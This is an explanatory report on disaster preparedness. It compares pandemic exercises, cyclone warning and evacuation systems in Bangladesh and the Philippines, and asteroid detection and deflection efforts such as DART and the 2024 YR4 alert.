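In the scenario, H7N9 bird flu began spreading between people in China, and tourists carried it abroad. HuffPost reports that it became a pandemic 47 days after the first outbreak. WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic 71 days after learning of the cases in Wuhan. *The New York Times* obtained a draft of the results. Its article, republished by Pulse Uganda as *Before virus outbreak, a cascade of warnings went unheeded*, reports an expected toll of 110 million Americans ill, 7.7 million hospitalized and 586,000 dead.

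Federal agencies competed over who was in charge, and states and hospitals struggled to find out what equipment was in the stockpiles. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Key Findings* (2020) adds that the government had set aside too little money for a severe influenza pandemic, and that nobody was sure whether states could redirect existing federal grants. Two of the main national plans did not explain how the government would organise itself with HHS in the lead.

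Few exercises have matched later events as closely as Crimson Contagion. Its simulated outbreak began in China and spread much as COVID-19 did, and the confusion it revealed over leadership and supplies recurred within months. The Trump administration reportedly did little about many of the lessons, though it had very little time. The draft report was from October 2019, and HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) is dated January 2020, when the real outbreak had already begun. A few months was too short to rebuild the stockpiles, but long enough to settle who was in charge and what states could do with their grants.

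The Netherlands also rehearsed an influenza epidemic in 2019. According to Rietveld and colleagues, this exercise dealt mostly with communication and with coordination between health-care managers, and left little room for the hard choices people face in a real pandemic. Participants later said that it could not be compared with COVID-19. One remarked that an exercise has no "face", whereas the pandemic involved exhausted colleagues and patients struggling to breathe. A hospital governor called the exercise very useful but said that nobody had thought such an outbreak would ever happen.

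The participants were speaking during or soon after the first wave, when any rehearsal would have seemed mild by comparison. But the hospital governor's remark suggests that people can complete an exercise competently without coming to believe in the danger, and better design may not fix that.

### An asteroid with six months' warning

In April 2021, with COVID-19 still spreading, the Planetary Defense Conference included an exercise on an imaginary asteroid. The conference brings together astronomers, engineers, lawyers and others who study the threat from asteroids and comets. This time, ten disaster managers who normally dealt with floods, storms and earthquakes joined them. Ravan and colleagues, several of whom worked for the organisations that hosted or took part in the conference, describe how the exercise ran over four days:

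- **Day 1.** Astronomers have found an object that might hit the Earth in about six months, anywhere on the planet.
- **Day 2.** Experts discuss whether a spacecraft could deflect the object or break it up.
- **Day 3.** An impact is now certain, somewhere in a large region that covers several countries. Experts present the likely damage, and the disaster managers begin to plan.
- **Day 4.** The disaster managers continue planning. By the end, the possible impact zone has narrowed to a corridor across the borders of Germany, Austria and the Czech Republic.

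Deflecting an asteroid requires several years of warning, so with six months left, the practical problem was evacuating people.

Evacuation was difficult mainly because the impact location stayed uncertain for so long. Ravan and colleagues give the example of a danger zone of 100 by 1,000 kilometres for an asteroid that would devastate only 10 by 10 kilometres. Officials could evacuate the whole zone, an area a thousand times larger than necessary, or wait for a better estimate and lose time that hospitals and farmers with large herds would need. Evacuees might also have no home to return to, so the paper recommends announcing reconstruction plans before the impact.

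The disaster managers also expected false information, people who denied that the asteroid existed, people who refused to leave and tourists who came to watch. The paper recommends "pre-bunking", or showing the public in advance how misleading claims work. One common trick is to present one person's opinion as equal to the findings of thousands of scientists. Officials should also expect people to check a warning with family and neighbours before acting on it, and should encourage those conversations early.

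Most of this advice comes from research on earlier disasters, but three points draw on COVID-19. First, the pandemic wore out responders, decision-makers and the public, and months of waiting for an asteroid could do the same, so planners should arrange mental health care for responders in advance. Second, plans must be adaptable. Before the pandemic, agencies had planned mass vaccination sites assuming ample supply and high demand, and they then had to adapt them. Third, people cooperated with lockdowns and helped one another far more than officials might have expected.

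The lesson about fatigue transfers best, because fatigue depends on how long an emergency lasts rather than on what causes it. The lesson about cooperation transfers less well, because people in an evacuation have to leave home, possibly for ever, and the PRIME Commission found that many people could not afford even to stay at home during lockdowns. The exercise could not test any of this, since it was a discussion among experts. It also set the impact in a region whose countries already had a shared system for sending each other rescue teams and equipment, and Ravan and colleagues doubt that other parts of the world would cope as well.

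A later American exercise gave officials much more time. In April 2024, NASA and the Federal Emergency Management Agency held a tabletop exercise about a hypothetical asteroid with a 72% chance of hitting Earth in about 14 years. That is long enough to send a spacecraft, but many participants doubted governments would pay for a mission to study the asteroid before they knew it would hit.

### Britain tries again

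Britain held Exercise Pegasus in the autumn of 2025, partly to correct the faults of Cygnus. In parliamentary records republished by the website Parallel Parliament (2025), the government describes it as the largest pandemic simulation in the country's history, with every department taking part. The simulated disease was caused by a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to a later statement on the site. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Three exercise days, in September and October, dealt in turn with how the disease emerged, attempts to contain it and efforts to limit the harm.

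Participants therefore had to practise the early weeks that Cygnus had skipped. According to the UK government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026), the organisers chose a scenario unlike earlier pandemics so that officials would not simply prepare for COVID-19 again.

Little has been published about the results so far. The UK government (2026) reported in its March strategy that Pegasus had revealed a need for clearer decision-making roles and guidance, particularly for local bodies. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reports that 17 local resilience forums had already complained of inconsistent guidance and a shortage of resources after Solaris, a tabletop exercise held to prepare for Pegasus.

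According to the strategy, in 2025 the Cabinet Office wrote a Pandemic Concept of Operations, which sets out who makes which decisions in central government. The report on Exercise Cygnus, held nine years earlier, had recommended such a document as its first key lesson.

Hallett wanted governments to publish a report within three months of any exercise and an action plan within six. In January 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that a final phase on recovery would follow in the summer and the full report in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). If the three months are counted from that final phase, the government may come close to meeting the deadline for the report, but local bodies will still have waited more than a year for the full findings from the first three days.

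### Why findings went unused

British exercises between 2003 and 2016 kept raising the same issues, including testing, isolation, border controls and spare capacity in hospitals and social care. At least three in 2016 raised the supply or use of protective equipment. Yet Rietveld and colleagues cite an estimate that Britain's influenza stockpile, worth £831 million in 2013, lost 40% of its value over the next six years.

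Hallett concludes that exercises had become "an end in themselves". Officials counted the work as done once they had written the report. More urgent events also kept interrupting the work, and the Cabinet Office had shifted staff or priorities for at least 32 emergencies since 2009.

Secrecy made this worse. The association that represents local councils got the Cygnus report only after another body went to court in 2020, and it did not learn about Alice until 2022. Its chief executive said that knowing about the possible need for quarantine would have changed local plans.

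This record may look worse than it is, because inquiries look for unfinished actions, and a gap that somebody quietly fixed after an exercise leaves little record. But the American case and the general findings of Rietveld and colleagues are similar, so the problem is probably not only British.

Hallett believes that Britain would have been far better prepared if officials had acted on the lessons and run exercises properly. That is probably true of the lessons from Alice, whose participants had asked about quarantine and wider testing. It is less clear for Cygnus, because most of its lessons, like the 2011 strategy, concerned coping with mass illness. Acting on all 22 lessons would mainly have improved the plans for social care and burials.

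### Whether exercises improve the response

The best argument for exercises is that people work better in a crisis with colleagues they already know. Participants in Cygnus praised the cooperation between agencies, and one said the exercise had shown people outside the health service that a pandemic was everyone's problem. Most of the eight local forums also revised and practised their plans in preparation, so some of the benefit came before the exercise began.

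The evidence for this is mostly what participants said afterwards. All 21 people who returned a feedback form after Exercise Alice agreed that it had met its aim, but the two most important actions from it were left unfinished. The 2018 MERS case is better evidence, because health workers used procedures developed after the exercise on a real patient. Specialist teams might have contained a single case without those procedures, though.

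Exercises can also do harm by reassuring people too much. Matt Hancock said that when he became health secretary, he heard about Cygnus and the board following it up, and concluded that everything was being dealt with. The board stopped meeting a few months later.

None of these exercises had a control group, so nobody can say how the same officials would have performed without them. The cross-country data are little help, since a country's score for exercising its plans had almost no correlation with its death rate. Rietveld and colleagues still list what makes an exercise effective as an open question. Only 8 of England's 42 or so local forums joined Cygnus, so researchers could in principle compare their 2020 response with that of the rest. But if the keenest forums were the ones that joined, they would probably have done better even without the exercise. A fairer test would randomly choose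 which areas exercise first, then give every area the same surprise drill.

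## What super-typhoons show about warning and evacuation

Severe tropical storms hit the same coasts often enough for people to learn from them, which is not true of pandemics or large asteroids. Typhoons, hurricanes and cyclones are regional names for the same kind of storm. About 20 typhoons a year strike the Philippines, according to Scientific American's *Monster Typhoon Exposes an Ill-prepared Philippines*. Bangladesh has fewer storms, but some have been far deadlier. *Assessing Risks from Cyclones for Human Lives and Livelihoods* counts 70 cyclones there since 1797, with about 1.5 million deaths. Eighteen of the cyclones were severe, or roughly one every 12 years, so many officials will face more than one in a career and can see whether the changes they made after the last one worked.

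### Bangladesh after the Bhola cyclone

The Bhola cyclone struck East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, on 12 November 1970 and killed between 300,000 and 500,000 people, more than any other tropical cyclone on record. Most deaths resulted from the *storm surge*, the rise of the sea as a storm drives water ashore. The surge reached about 10 metres. The Bay of Bengal narrows towards Bangladesh, which makes surges higher, and much of the coast is low and crowded.

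In the early 1970s, the government of Bangladesh and the country's Red Crescent Society set up the Cyclone Preparedness Programme to get warnings to villages. The national weather service tracks each storm by radar and satellite and issues bulletins. Volunteers then walk through their communities with megaphones and hand-held sirens. If the government advises people to leave, the volunteers help those who would struggle to reach a shelter alone, such as disabled people, frail older people and pregnant women. *Building Resilience from the Grassroots* puts the number of volunteers at 76,000, in 3,801 village units of ten women and ten men each.

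The shelters are older than the programme. *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters* recounts that after cyclones in 1960 and 1961 killed around 20,000 people, the government built 132 two-storey council offices whose upper floors could serve as refuges. Haque, Hashizume and colleagues report in *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh* that there were 1,500 shelters by 2007, some large enough for 5,000 people. The country had also built about 4,000 kilometres of coastal embankments and replanted mangrove forest.

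| Cyclone | Highest wind (km/h) | Highest surge (m) | Deaths in Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965, first storm | 161 | 7.6 | 19,300 |
| 1965, second storm | 217 | 3.6 | 870 |
| 1970, Bhola | 224 | 10.0 | 300,000 to 500,000 |
| 1985 | 154 | 4.6 | 11,000 |
| 1991, Gorky | 225 | 7.6 | About 139,000 |
| 1997 | 232 | 4.6 | 150 |
| 2007, Sidr | 223 | 3 to 6 (reports differ) | 3,360 to 4,234 |

Death tolls have since fallen further. *A comprehensive review on sustainable coastal zone management in Bangladesh* reports fewer than 10 deaths from Cyclone Fani and about 20 from Cyclone Amphan in 2020.

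### How much of the fall preparation explains

Haque and colleagues describe a hundredfold fall in deaths between 1970 and 2007. That exaggerates the progress because it starts from the worst storm on record. The second cyclone of 1965, before the programme existed, had winds nearly as strong as Sidr's but killed 870 people, fewer than Sidr did. Its surge was only 3.6 metres. Deaths can depend more on the height of the water and where it comes ashore than on the wind.

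Sidr was also a less dangerous storm than Gorky, though their winds were similar. Paul (2009), in *Why relatively fewer people died*, attributes part of the lower death toll to how long the storm and its surge lasted, where and when Sidr came ashore, and the embankments. Down To Earth's *Cyclone in Bangladesh* adds that Sidr arrived at low tide and that the Sundarbans mangrove forest absorbed some of its force.

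Cyclone Gorky in 1991 suggests that the volunteers do not deserve all the credit. They had been at work for nearly two decades when it killed about 139,000 people. Flooding had left only two in five shelters usable, so many people who heeded a warning would have had nowhere safe to go.

In 1994, a cyclone about as strong as the 1991 one followed almost the same path at the same time of year and killed about 350 people. This is the best evidence that preparation works, because three years is too short for economic growth or better housing to have made much difference. However, the tide may have affected the death toll, and people who remembered 1991 may have needed less persuading to leave.

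A comparison with Myanmar also suggests that warnings and shelters save lives. Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar in May 2008, six months after Sidr, and left more than 138,000 people dead or missing. Forecasters abroad had warned of it several days ahead. But Haque and colleagues report that the warning spread poorly and local authorities did little planning, and people in the flooded delta had almost no shelters and little experience of surges. Myanmar and Bangladesh were both poor, so income does not explain why Nargis killed so many more people than Sidr, though the shape of the coast may explain some of the difference.

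Growth and housing have helped. In Bangladesh, households with radios had lower death rates in cyclones, and Haque and colleagues note that death rates can be twice as high where people have no sturdy building to shelter in. But a factor of two could not by itself produce a hundredfold fall. Dialogue Earth's *How Bangladesh is beating the odds on climate disaster deaths* describes an investigation by The New Humanitarian that compared countries with similar disaster risk and economies. Bangladesh, Cuba, Vietnam and the Philippines were among those with surprisingly few deaths.

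Preparation has therefore probably saved a great many lives, but nobody knows how many. Haque and colleagues suggest that shelters, embankments and awareness campaigns have saved "millions of lives", though they concede that there is no scientific evidence on the precise effect of these measures. Even allowing for population growth, that figure is hard to believe, because all the cyclones since 1797 killed about 1.5 million people.

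Many people still stay at home when told to evacuate. For *Hazard Warnings and Responses to Evacuation Orders* (2019), Paul and Dutt interviewed 257 survivors of Sidr to find out why thousands had ignored orders to leave. Other research cited by Haque and colleagues found that people stayed because they feared for their property, remembered false alarms or disliked the state of the shelters. Haque and colleagues recommend replacing a few large shelters with many small ones, so that every home is within two kilometres of one. The shelters could serve as schools or mosques the rest of the time.

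### Haiyan

Typhoon Haiyan reached the central Philippines on 8 November 2013 and killed more than 6,000 people, even though the forecast was good. PAGASA, the national weather agency, predicted a surge of 15 feet (4.6 metres) for the city of Tacloban as early as 36 hours before the storm, according to Weather Underground. The water rose about 5 metres, and parts of the city are less than 3 metres above sea level.

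A press report reposted on the blog roilogolez (2013) says that only about 15,300 of Tacloban's 220,000 residents, or 7%, went to the city's shelters. The mayor had told his staff that the surge could reach five metres. He later said he had made up the number, hoping to scare people into moving. Five metres was almost exactly what PAGASA had forecast, so he may never have received the official figure.

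The main problem was the term "storm surge", which many residents and officials did not understand. Oscar Lizardo, a government weather scientist, told Devex in *Storm surge lost in translation and interpretation* that the warning was proper but people at the grassroots did not know what a surge was. He had an interest in defending the warning, but other evidence supports him. Researchers compared 100 people who drowned in Haiyan with 100 survivors. According to relatives and others who knew them, all the dead had heard that a typhoon was coming, but 88% had not understood the surge message.

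The odds of having stayed at home were ten times as high among the dead as among the survivors, with a 95% range of 3.8 to 29. This ratio probably overstates how much safer it was to evacuate. All the drowned people in the study were found in or near their homes, so the study left out anyone who died in an evacuation centre.

Some people died in evacuation centres, several of which were single-storey schools too weak to withstand the waves. The Humanitarian Practice Network calls these centres "deathtraps" and concludes that the Office of Civil Defense, which was supposed to check them, did so badly or not at all. The Inquirer's *Why 'Yolanda' was so deadly* (Yolanda was Haiyan's local name) reports that whole families in the town of Hernani left flimsy houses for a low-lying school and died there. A solid school is a reasonable refuge from wind, but people in Tacloban told a presidential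 aide that they had been ready for the wind and "not ready for the water".

EARTH Magazine's *Super-typhoon Haiyan tests Philippines warning protocols* reports that residents thought they knew typhoons but had never experienced one with winds as strong as Haiyan's. Experience with ordinary storms can leave people overconfident when an extreme one arrives. The same could happen with disease if officials who have handled several small outbreaks expect the next one to be similar.

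The Philippines learned from Haiyan. In December 2014 the authorities carried out an evacuation on a new scale, moving more than a million people out of the path of Typhoon Hagupit, and 18 people died. Hagupit was much weaker than Haiyan at landfall, so the difference in death tolls does not measure how much the country's response had improved.

### Storms during the pandemic

Cyclone shelters crowd people together, so during COVID-19, protecting people from a storm could expose them to infection. When Cyclone Amphan approached India and Bangladesh in May 2020, both countries were trying to keep people apart. Indian officials planned to fill shelters to only about half their normal capacity.

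Bangladesh added about 10,500 temporary shelters to its existing 4,171 and evacuated about 2.4 million people. That averages about 160 people per shelter, compared with 575 without the added shelters. Many of the temporary shelters were schools, which were easier to use because the pandemic had already closed them. Volunteers handed out masks and soap.

Amphan killed about 20 people in Bangladesh and roughly 100 in India, and luck helped keep the toll that low. The storm peaked about an hour from high tide, and Down To Earth's *Cyclone Amphan and high tide* quotes experts who thought the damage to the Sundarbans would have been far worse if the two had coincided.

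Typhoon Goni hit the Philippine island of Catanduanes on 1 November 2020, with some of the strongest winds ever estimated for a storm at landfall. Local governments had been told to open extra evacuation centres, limit the number of families in each room and set aside space for anyone with COVID-19 symptoms. They evacuated hundreds of thousands of people before the storm arrived, and about 25 people died.

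Nobody knows how many infections the shelters caused, because testing was sparse and cases were already rising in Bangladesh and eastern India. A rough calculation still suggests that evacuating was right. Suppose that crowding infects an extra 100 of every 1,000 evacuees and that the virus kills 5 of every 1,000 people infected. Evacuation then causes one death for every 2,000 people moved, not counting deaths among people they infect later. Far more than 1 in 2,000 of those who stay in the path of a deep surge may drown. For people in sturdy houses on high ground, staying could be safer, so planners needed precise maps of who had to move.

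### Recent storms

Two typhoons that hit the Philippines in November 2025 again showed the contrast between the dangers of wind and water. Kalmaegi killed more than 200 people, many of them in flash floods around Cebu. Days later Fung-wong, a super-typhoon by the Philippine definition, killed far fewer after the authorities had evacuated more than a million people.

In July 2026, Typhoon Bavi approached Taiwan with winds of up to 155 km/h. It was the largest storm by area to threaten the island in over 30 years, and more than 2,000 people there had left their homes by 10 July. Rain linked to Bavi had already caused a landslide on the Philippine island of Mindanao, far from the storm's path, which killed at least 15 people, according to The Straits Times' *Landslide kills 15 in Philippines as biggest typhoon in decades nears Taiwan* (2026). Typhoon Noul struck Mindanao later that month, killing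 three people and affecting 295,066, according to a preliminary count in Xinhua's *Typhoon Noul death toll rises to 3 in Philippines* (2026).

Death tolls this low would have been unusual on the coast of Bangladesh fifty years ago. But neither Bavi nor Noul sent a five-metre surge into a Philippine city, so they do not show how the country would cope with another Haiyan. The Mindanao landslide also suggests that warnings still work best for people on a storm's forecast track.

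### What early warning is worth

The most widely quoted evidence comes from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the World Meteorological Organization, which compare disaster deaths per capita in countries with more and less complete warning systems. Mortality is 6.1 times as high in the group with less complete systems, according to Global Issues' *From Japan to Rwanda, early warnings are saving lives* (2026). If warnings caused the whole difference, a country that moved from the worse group to the better one would avoid 84% of its disaster deaths.

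They almost certainly do not. Countries with good warning systems also tend to have stronger buildings, better hospitals and richer citizens, and UNDRR itself notes that they are better governed. The same problem affects comparisons of preparedness scores with COVID-19 deaths. The ratio is also unstable, since Global Issues' *Disaster risk reduction* (2022) gave it as eight.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has said that 24 hours' notice can reduce damage by up to 30% (Global Issues, *Climate science and early warnings key to saving lives*, 2025). In a day people can move boats, vehicles and livestock, but not houses or roads.

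Benefit-cost ratios need even more care. UNDRR says returns on disaster risk reduction in poor, high-risk countries "regularly exceed 10:1", but this covers much more than warnings. In a 2012 World Bank paper, the economist Stéphane Hallegatte calculated the benefits of warnings and weather services specifically. He scaled estimates of what forecasts save in Europe to developing countries, allowing for their larger populations and greater exposure to hazards. Bringing their services up to rich-country standards would cost about $1 billion a year.

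| Yearly benefit in Hallegatte's estimate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Property saved from disasters | $0.3 billion | $2 billion |
| 23,000 lives saved | $0.7 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Everyday uses of forecasts, as in farming and energy | $3 billion | $30 billion |
| Total, rounded | $4 billion | $36 billion |

Most of the benefit behind the resulting ratio of between 4 and 36 comes from ordinary weather forecasts. Reducing disaster losses alone would return between $1 and $5.50 per dollar spent. But Hallegatte valued each life at only about $30,000 to $150,000. At the $1.3 million that Glennerster and colleagues used for pandemics, the lives saved would alone be worth $30 billion a year. The case for warnings therefore looks strong, but the size of the return depends on the value placed on a life and on whether forecasts would prevent as much harm in poor countries as they do in Europe.

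### Who receives a warning

In 2022 UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched Early Warnings for All, which aims to protect everyone on Earth by the end of 2027. By November 2026, 136 countries, or 70%, reported having a warning system that covers several hazards, 17 more than in March 2025. But the head of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction thinks the target is unlikely to be met (Jessop, Aquino and Sharma, 2026, *Disaster warning systems race to keep pace with galloping climate risks*).

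The count of countries overstates the programme's progress. Only 64 countries have some capability in all four parts of a full warning system: knowledge of the risks, monitoring and forecasting, sending out the warning, and being prepared to respond. In a 2025 survey of people who had been through a disaster in the previous five years, 95% in East Asia had received a warning, but only 47% in Central and Western Africa had. Three in four of the people warned in upper-middle-income countries could do something in response, but in poorer countries fewer than half could.

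Sending people a warning costs far less than giving them somewhere to go and a way to get there. Cell broadcast sends an alert to all phones in an area at once, and Jessop and colleagues report a UN estimate that $500 million would set it up in every country and maintain it for three years.

Even good warning systems miss some events. Nepal had flood warnings in August 2026, when a glacier collapsed and sent rock, ice and water down a valley too fast for the monitors to report it. The headmaster of one school evacuated 900 pupils after phone calls from people further up the valley. He said they would all have died if he had waited for the official alert.

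Some of the capacity to evacuate people from storm surges can also be used for other hazards, such as tsunamis. In July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake near Kamchatka, in Russia's far east, caused a tsunami. Global Issues reports that the warning centre for the Pacific sent its first message within 10 minutes and that Japan evacuated about 1.9 million people.

### Where the comparison with COVID-19 fails

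Most governments had weeks to act on COVID-19, longer than they get with any typhoon, but a typhoon forecast is easier to use. It gives the place, the hour and the likely depth of water, and within days people can see whether it was right. In January 2020, nobody could tell a mayor when the virus would arrive or how many people it would kill.

Storms also return often enough for officials to correct their mistakes. Bangladesh learned in 1991 that many of its shelters were unusable, and had a chance to do better three years later. Pandemics as intense as COVID-19 may be 59 years or more apart, so most of the officials who learned from one will have retired before the next. Their successors will need exercises and written plans in place of the experience that coastal towns get from repeated storms.

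An evacuation may last only a night or two, so its success is weak evidence that people will stay at home for months. A mistaken evacuation also does fairly little harm compared with a mistaken lockdown. The practice of evacuating early whenever a storm looks dangerous is therefore a better argument for early testing and tracing in a pandemic than for closing everything.

After a storm, most of the world is also still able to help, though help may come slowly or not at all. Days after Haiyan, so little aid had reached Tacloban that people were crowding its airport to leave, and after Nargis, Myanmar kept foreign aid workers out of the worst-hit areas. But in early 2020, nearly every country wanted the same masks and ventilators at once. Planners who rely on outside supplies after a typhoon cannot count on them in a pandemic, so they need to hold more of their own.

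## How the world prepared for asteroid impacts

No asteroid impact in modern times has killed more than a handful of people, so governments have had no recent catastrophe to learn from. They have still paid for telescopes to find dangerous asteroids, agreed on who should issue warnings and tested a way to deflect one. This makes asteroids a partial exception to the rule that governments prepare only after a disaster.

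### Why governments acted without a disaster

Before 1980, few people outside a small group of specialists thought of impacts as a present danger. That year, the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two chemists reported that a thin layer of 66-million-year-old clay held far more iridium than ordinary rock. Iridium is scarce in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids, so they proposed that an asteroid about 10 kilometres across had killed off the dinosaurs. In 1991, geologists identified a crater of the right age in Mexico.

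In 1989, an asteroid a few hundred metres across passed within about 700,000 kilometres of Earth, and astronomers noticed it only afterwards. Congress asked NASA to study how to find such objects. NASA's advisers proposed a network of new telescopes in 1992, but Congress did not fund it.

In July 1994, about twenty pieces of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter. Astronomers had predicted the collisions about a year ahead, so they were watching with telescopes around the world. The largest pieces left dark marks roughly as wide as the Earth. That same month, a committee of the House of Representatives asked NASA for a plan to catalogue large asteroids and comets. The availability heuristic may explain the timing, because people could now picture an impact even though nobody had died in one.

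In 1998, NASA promised Congress that it would find 90% of near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre across within ten years, and it reached that target around 2010. In 2005, Congress set a harder target of finding 90% of those over 140 metres by the end of 2020.

The first search was also cheap. NASA spent about $4 million a year on it for most of the 2000s, and no industry lost money when astronomers found an asteroid. The search could also be finished, because once astronomers know an asteroid's orbit well, they can usually rule out an impact for the next century, whereas new viruses keep appearing.

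A minor disaster, the Chelyabinsk explosion of 2013, did help later. NASA's spending on the search for asteroids had risen to about $20 million a year by 2012, and it doubled by 2014.

### How many asteroids the surveys have found

Surveys have found nearly all near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide. The US government estimated in 2023 that 42% of those over 140 metres had been found, but that share depends on how many exist. NASA usually assumes about 25,000, so 42% is about 10,500 asteroids. If the total is 22,800, as Nugent and colleagues assumed, those 10,500 were 46% of it. Astronomers have found a few hundred more each year since then, so the share is probably around half. NASA has missed the 2020 deadline by a wide margin.

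Two new telescopes should speed up the search. One of them, the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, can photograph the whole southern sky every few nights. When it released its first images in June 2025, it had found 2,104 new asteroids in about ten hours of observing, including seven near-Earth objects.

The other is NEO Surveyor, a NASA space telescope that will detect asteroids by their heat. It should find objects that reflect little sunlight, and it can search closer to the Sun than ground telescopes can. It is meant to find two-thirds of the asteroids over 140 metres within five years of launch. NASA has committed to launching it by June 2028. The International Asteroid Warning Network's meeting notes, *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025), record that the telescope was then in its critical design review and that astronomers expected its data from late 2027.

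### How a small push prevents an impact

An asteroid hits the Earth only if both reach the same point at the same time. The Earth moves its own width in about seven minutes, so changing the asteroid's arrival time by a few minutes can make it miss.

The simplest method is a *kinetic impactor*, a spacecraft that crashes into the asteroid and changes its speed slightly. The change in speed also alters the time the asteroid takes to go around the Sun, so its position shifts further with every orbit. For a push along a nearly circular orbit, the shift is roughly

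shift ≈ 3 × Δv × t,

where Δv is the change in speed and t is the time between the push and the expected impact. The 3 is there because the asteroid's new orbit has a different length as well as a different speed.

Suppose a spacecraft changes an asteroid's speed by 1 centimetre per second ten years before it would hit Earth. Over ten years (about 316 million seconds), Δv × t is 3,160 kilometres, and the asteroid shifts by about three times that, or 9,500 kilometres. The Earth's radius is 6,400 kilometres, but because its gravity pulls in asteroids that would otherwise just miss, the effective radius is about 8,000 kilometres for an asteroid approaching at 15 kilometres per second. The push would therefore probably be enough, though the result depends on the angle between the two paths. With only one year's notice, the same push would shift the asteroid by 950 kilometres, and it would still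 hit.

### What DART achieved

NASA tried the method on 26 September 2022 with the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART). A spacecraft of about 580 kilograms hit Dimorphos, an asteroid 151 metres wide, at about 6 kilometres per second. Dimorphos was never a threat. NASA chose it because it orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos, so astronomers could measure the effect within weeks by timing its orbit. The collision slowed Dimorphos and dropped it into a tighter orbit, which took about 32 minutes less than the original 11 hours and 55 minutes.

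Scientists calculated that the asteroid's speed had changed by about 2.7 millimetres per second. The spacecraft's momentum accounted for less than a third of that change. The rest came from rock that the crash threw backwards, which pushed the asteroid the way exhaust pushes a rocket.

DART showed that the method works, but one spacecraft like it would rarely be enough for an asteroid this large. By the formula above, a change in speed of 2.7 millimetres per second shifts the asteroid's position on arrival by about 260 kilometres for each year of notice, so a shift of 8,000 kilometres would take about 31 years' notice. With ten years' notice, a mission would need more than three times the push, from several spacecraft or a much heavier one.

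The debris is the hardest part to predict because it depends on what the asteroid is made of and how loosely it holds together. The European Space Agency (ESA) sent a second spacecraft, Hera, to examine the damage, and it has now arrived. *First Images Reveal Results of NASA's Asteroid-Smashing Mission* (Greenwood, 2026) describes Hera's November pictures. They show that DART flattened one whole face of Dimorphos into a crater and left the asteroid tumbling, while the boulder fields elsewhere look unchanged. They also show hundreds of boulders orbiting the asteroid pair. The team had not expected these boulders, which could affect how close Hera can safely fly.

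Hera should move closer in December 2026 and release two small satellites in January 2027, partly to study the interior of Dimorphos. Even with those results, engineers will have only one test on one asteroid, and a different asteroid might react differently.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile found an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that had passed the Earth two days earlier at about twice the distance of the Moon. It was between 40 and 90 metres across, roughly the size of the object that flattened the forest at Tunguska. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that three centres, at NASA, ESA and a separate group called NEODyS, soon identified a possible impact on 22 December 2032.

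Governments had already settled what should happen next. In December 2013, the UN General Assembly endorsed two bodies that diplomats and astronomers had been planning for years. One is the warning network, IAWN, which had 61 members in 28 countries by February 2025. The other is the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), in which space agencies consider whether and how to deflect an asteroid. They agreed on these thresholds:

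| Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | Over 10 m | IAWN notifies SMPAG and the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, which informs every member state |
| Over 1% | Over 50 m | SMPAG starts to consider space missions |
| Over 10% | Not given in the meeting notes | IAWN notifies again, and planning on the ground should begin |

The chance of impact rose above 1% on 27 January 2025. The three centres checked that their results agreed, and two days later IAWN sent its first formal notification, which put the chance of impact at 1.3%. The UN office forwarded the notification to national delegations.

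SMPAG was then in the middle of an exercise about an invented asteroid. According to SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025), the agencies discussed the real asteroid in early February and concluded that it was too early to act. This was reasonable, because astronomers could still observe the asteroid for another two months and nobody was sure it was over 50 metres.

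The asteroid was fading as it moved away, so observers needed larger and larger telescopes, and a bright Moon stopped them for about a week in February. The odds of impact peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, the highest NASA had recorded for an object of that size or larger, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). ESA's estimate peaked at 2.8%. NASA's *Additional Observations Continue to Reduce Chance of Asteroid Impact in 2032* (2025) reports that new observations lowered NASA's figure to 1.5% the next day and 0.28% the day after. IAWN sent its all-clear on 24 February. In less than six months, 63 observing stations contributed 504 measurements.

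The asteroid still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon, an impact that might have thrown debris at satellites. The James Webb Space Telescope observed it again in February 2026, when it was too faint for any other telescope. NASA (2026) now expects it to miss the Moon by 21,200 kilometres. The latest assessment, *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026), concludes that the asteroid is about 61 metres wide and cannot hit the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

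### Why the odds rose before they fell

The rising odds alarmed people, but the asteroid's path had not changed. Astronomers never know an orbit exactly, so they calculate a range of places where the asteroid could be on the day. If that range is a line a million kilometres long, with the Earth somewhere on it and every position equally likely, the chance of a hit is about 1.3%, because the Earth is nearly 13,000 kilometres wide.

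Better observations then shorten the line to 420,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance of impact rises to 3.1%, because the Earth covers a larger part of the line. If more observations shorten the line again, the Earth will probably be beyond its end, and the chance will drop almost to zero. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* describes this rise and fall as a well-understood pattern.

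The 3.1% estimate can be correct even though the asteroid will miss. If astronomers' odds are sound, about 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach 3.1% will miss, and about three will hit. Officials who dismiss the next alert because this asteroid will miss would make the same error as people who ignore a cyclone warning after a false alarm.

Astronomers can sometimes end an alert sooner by finding the asteroid in old images. In 2004 the much larger asteroid Apophis briefly had an almost 3% chance of hitting Earth, until astronomers found it in images taken three months before its discovery. They also searched old images for 2024 YR4, and one set from 2016 covered the place where it would have been if it were on course to hit in 2032. They didn't see it there, but it would have been so faint that its absence didn't rule out an impact.

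### Why asteroids are easier to report than outbreaks

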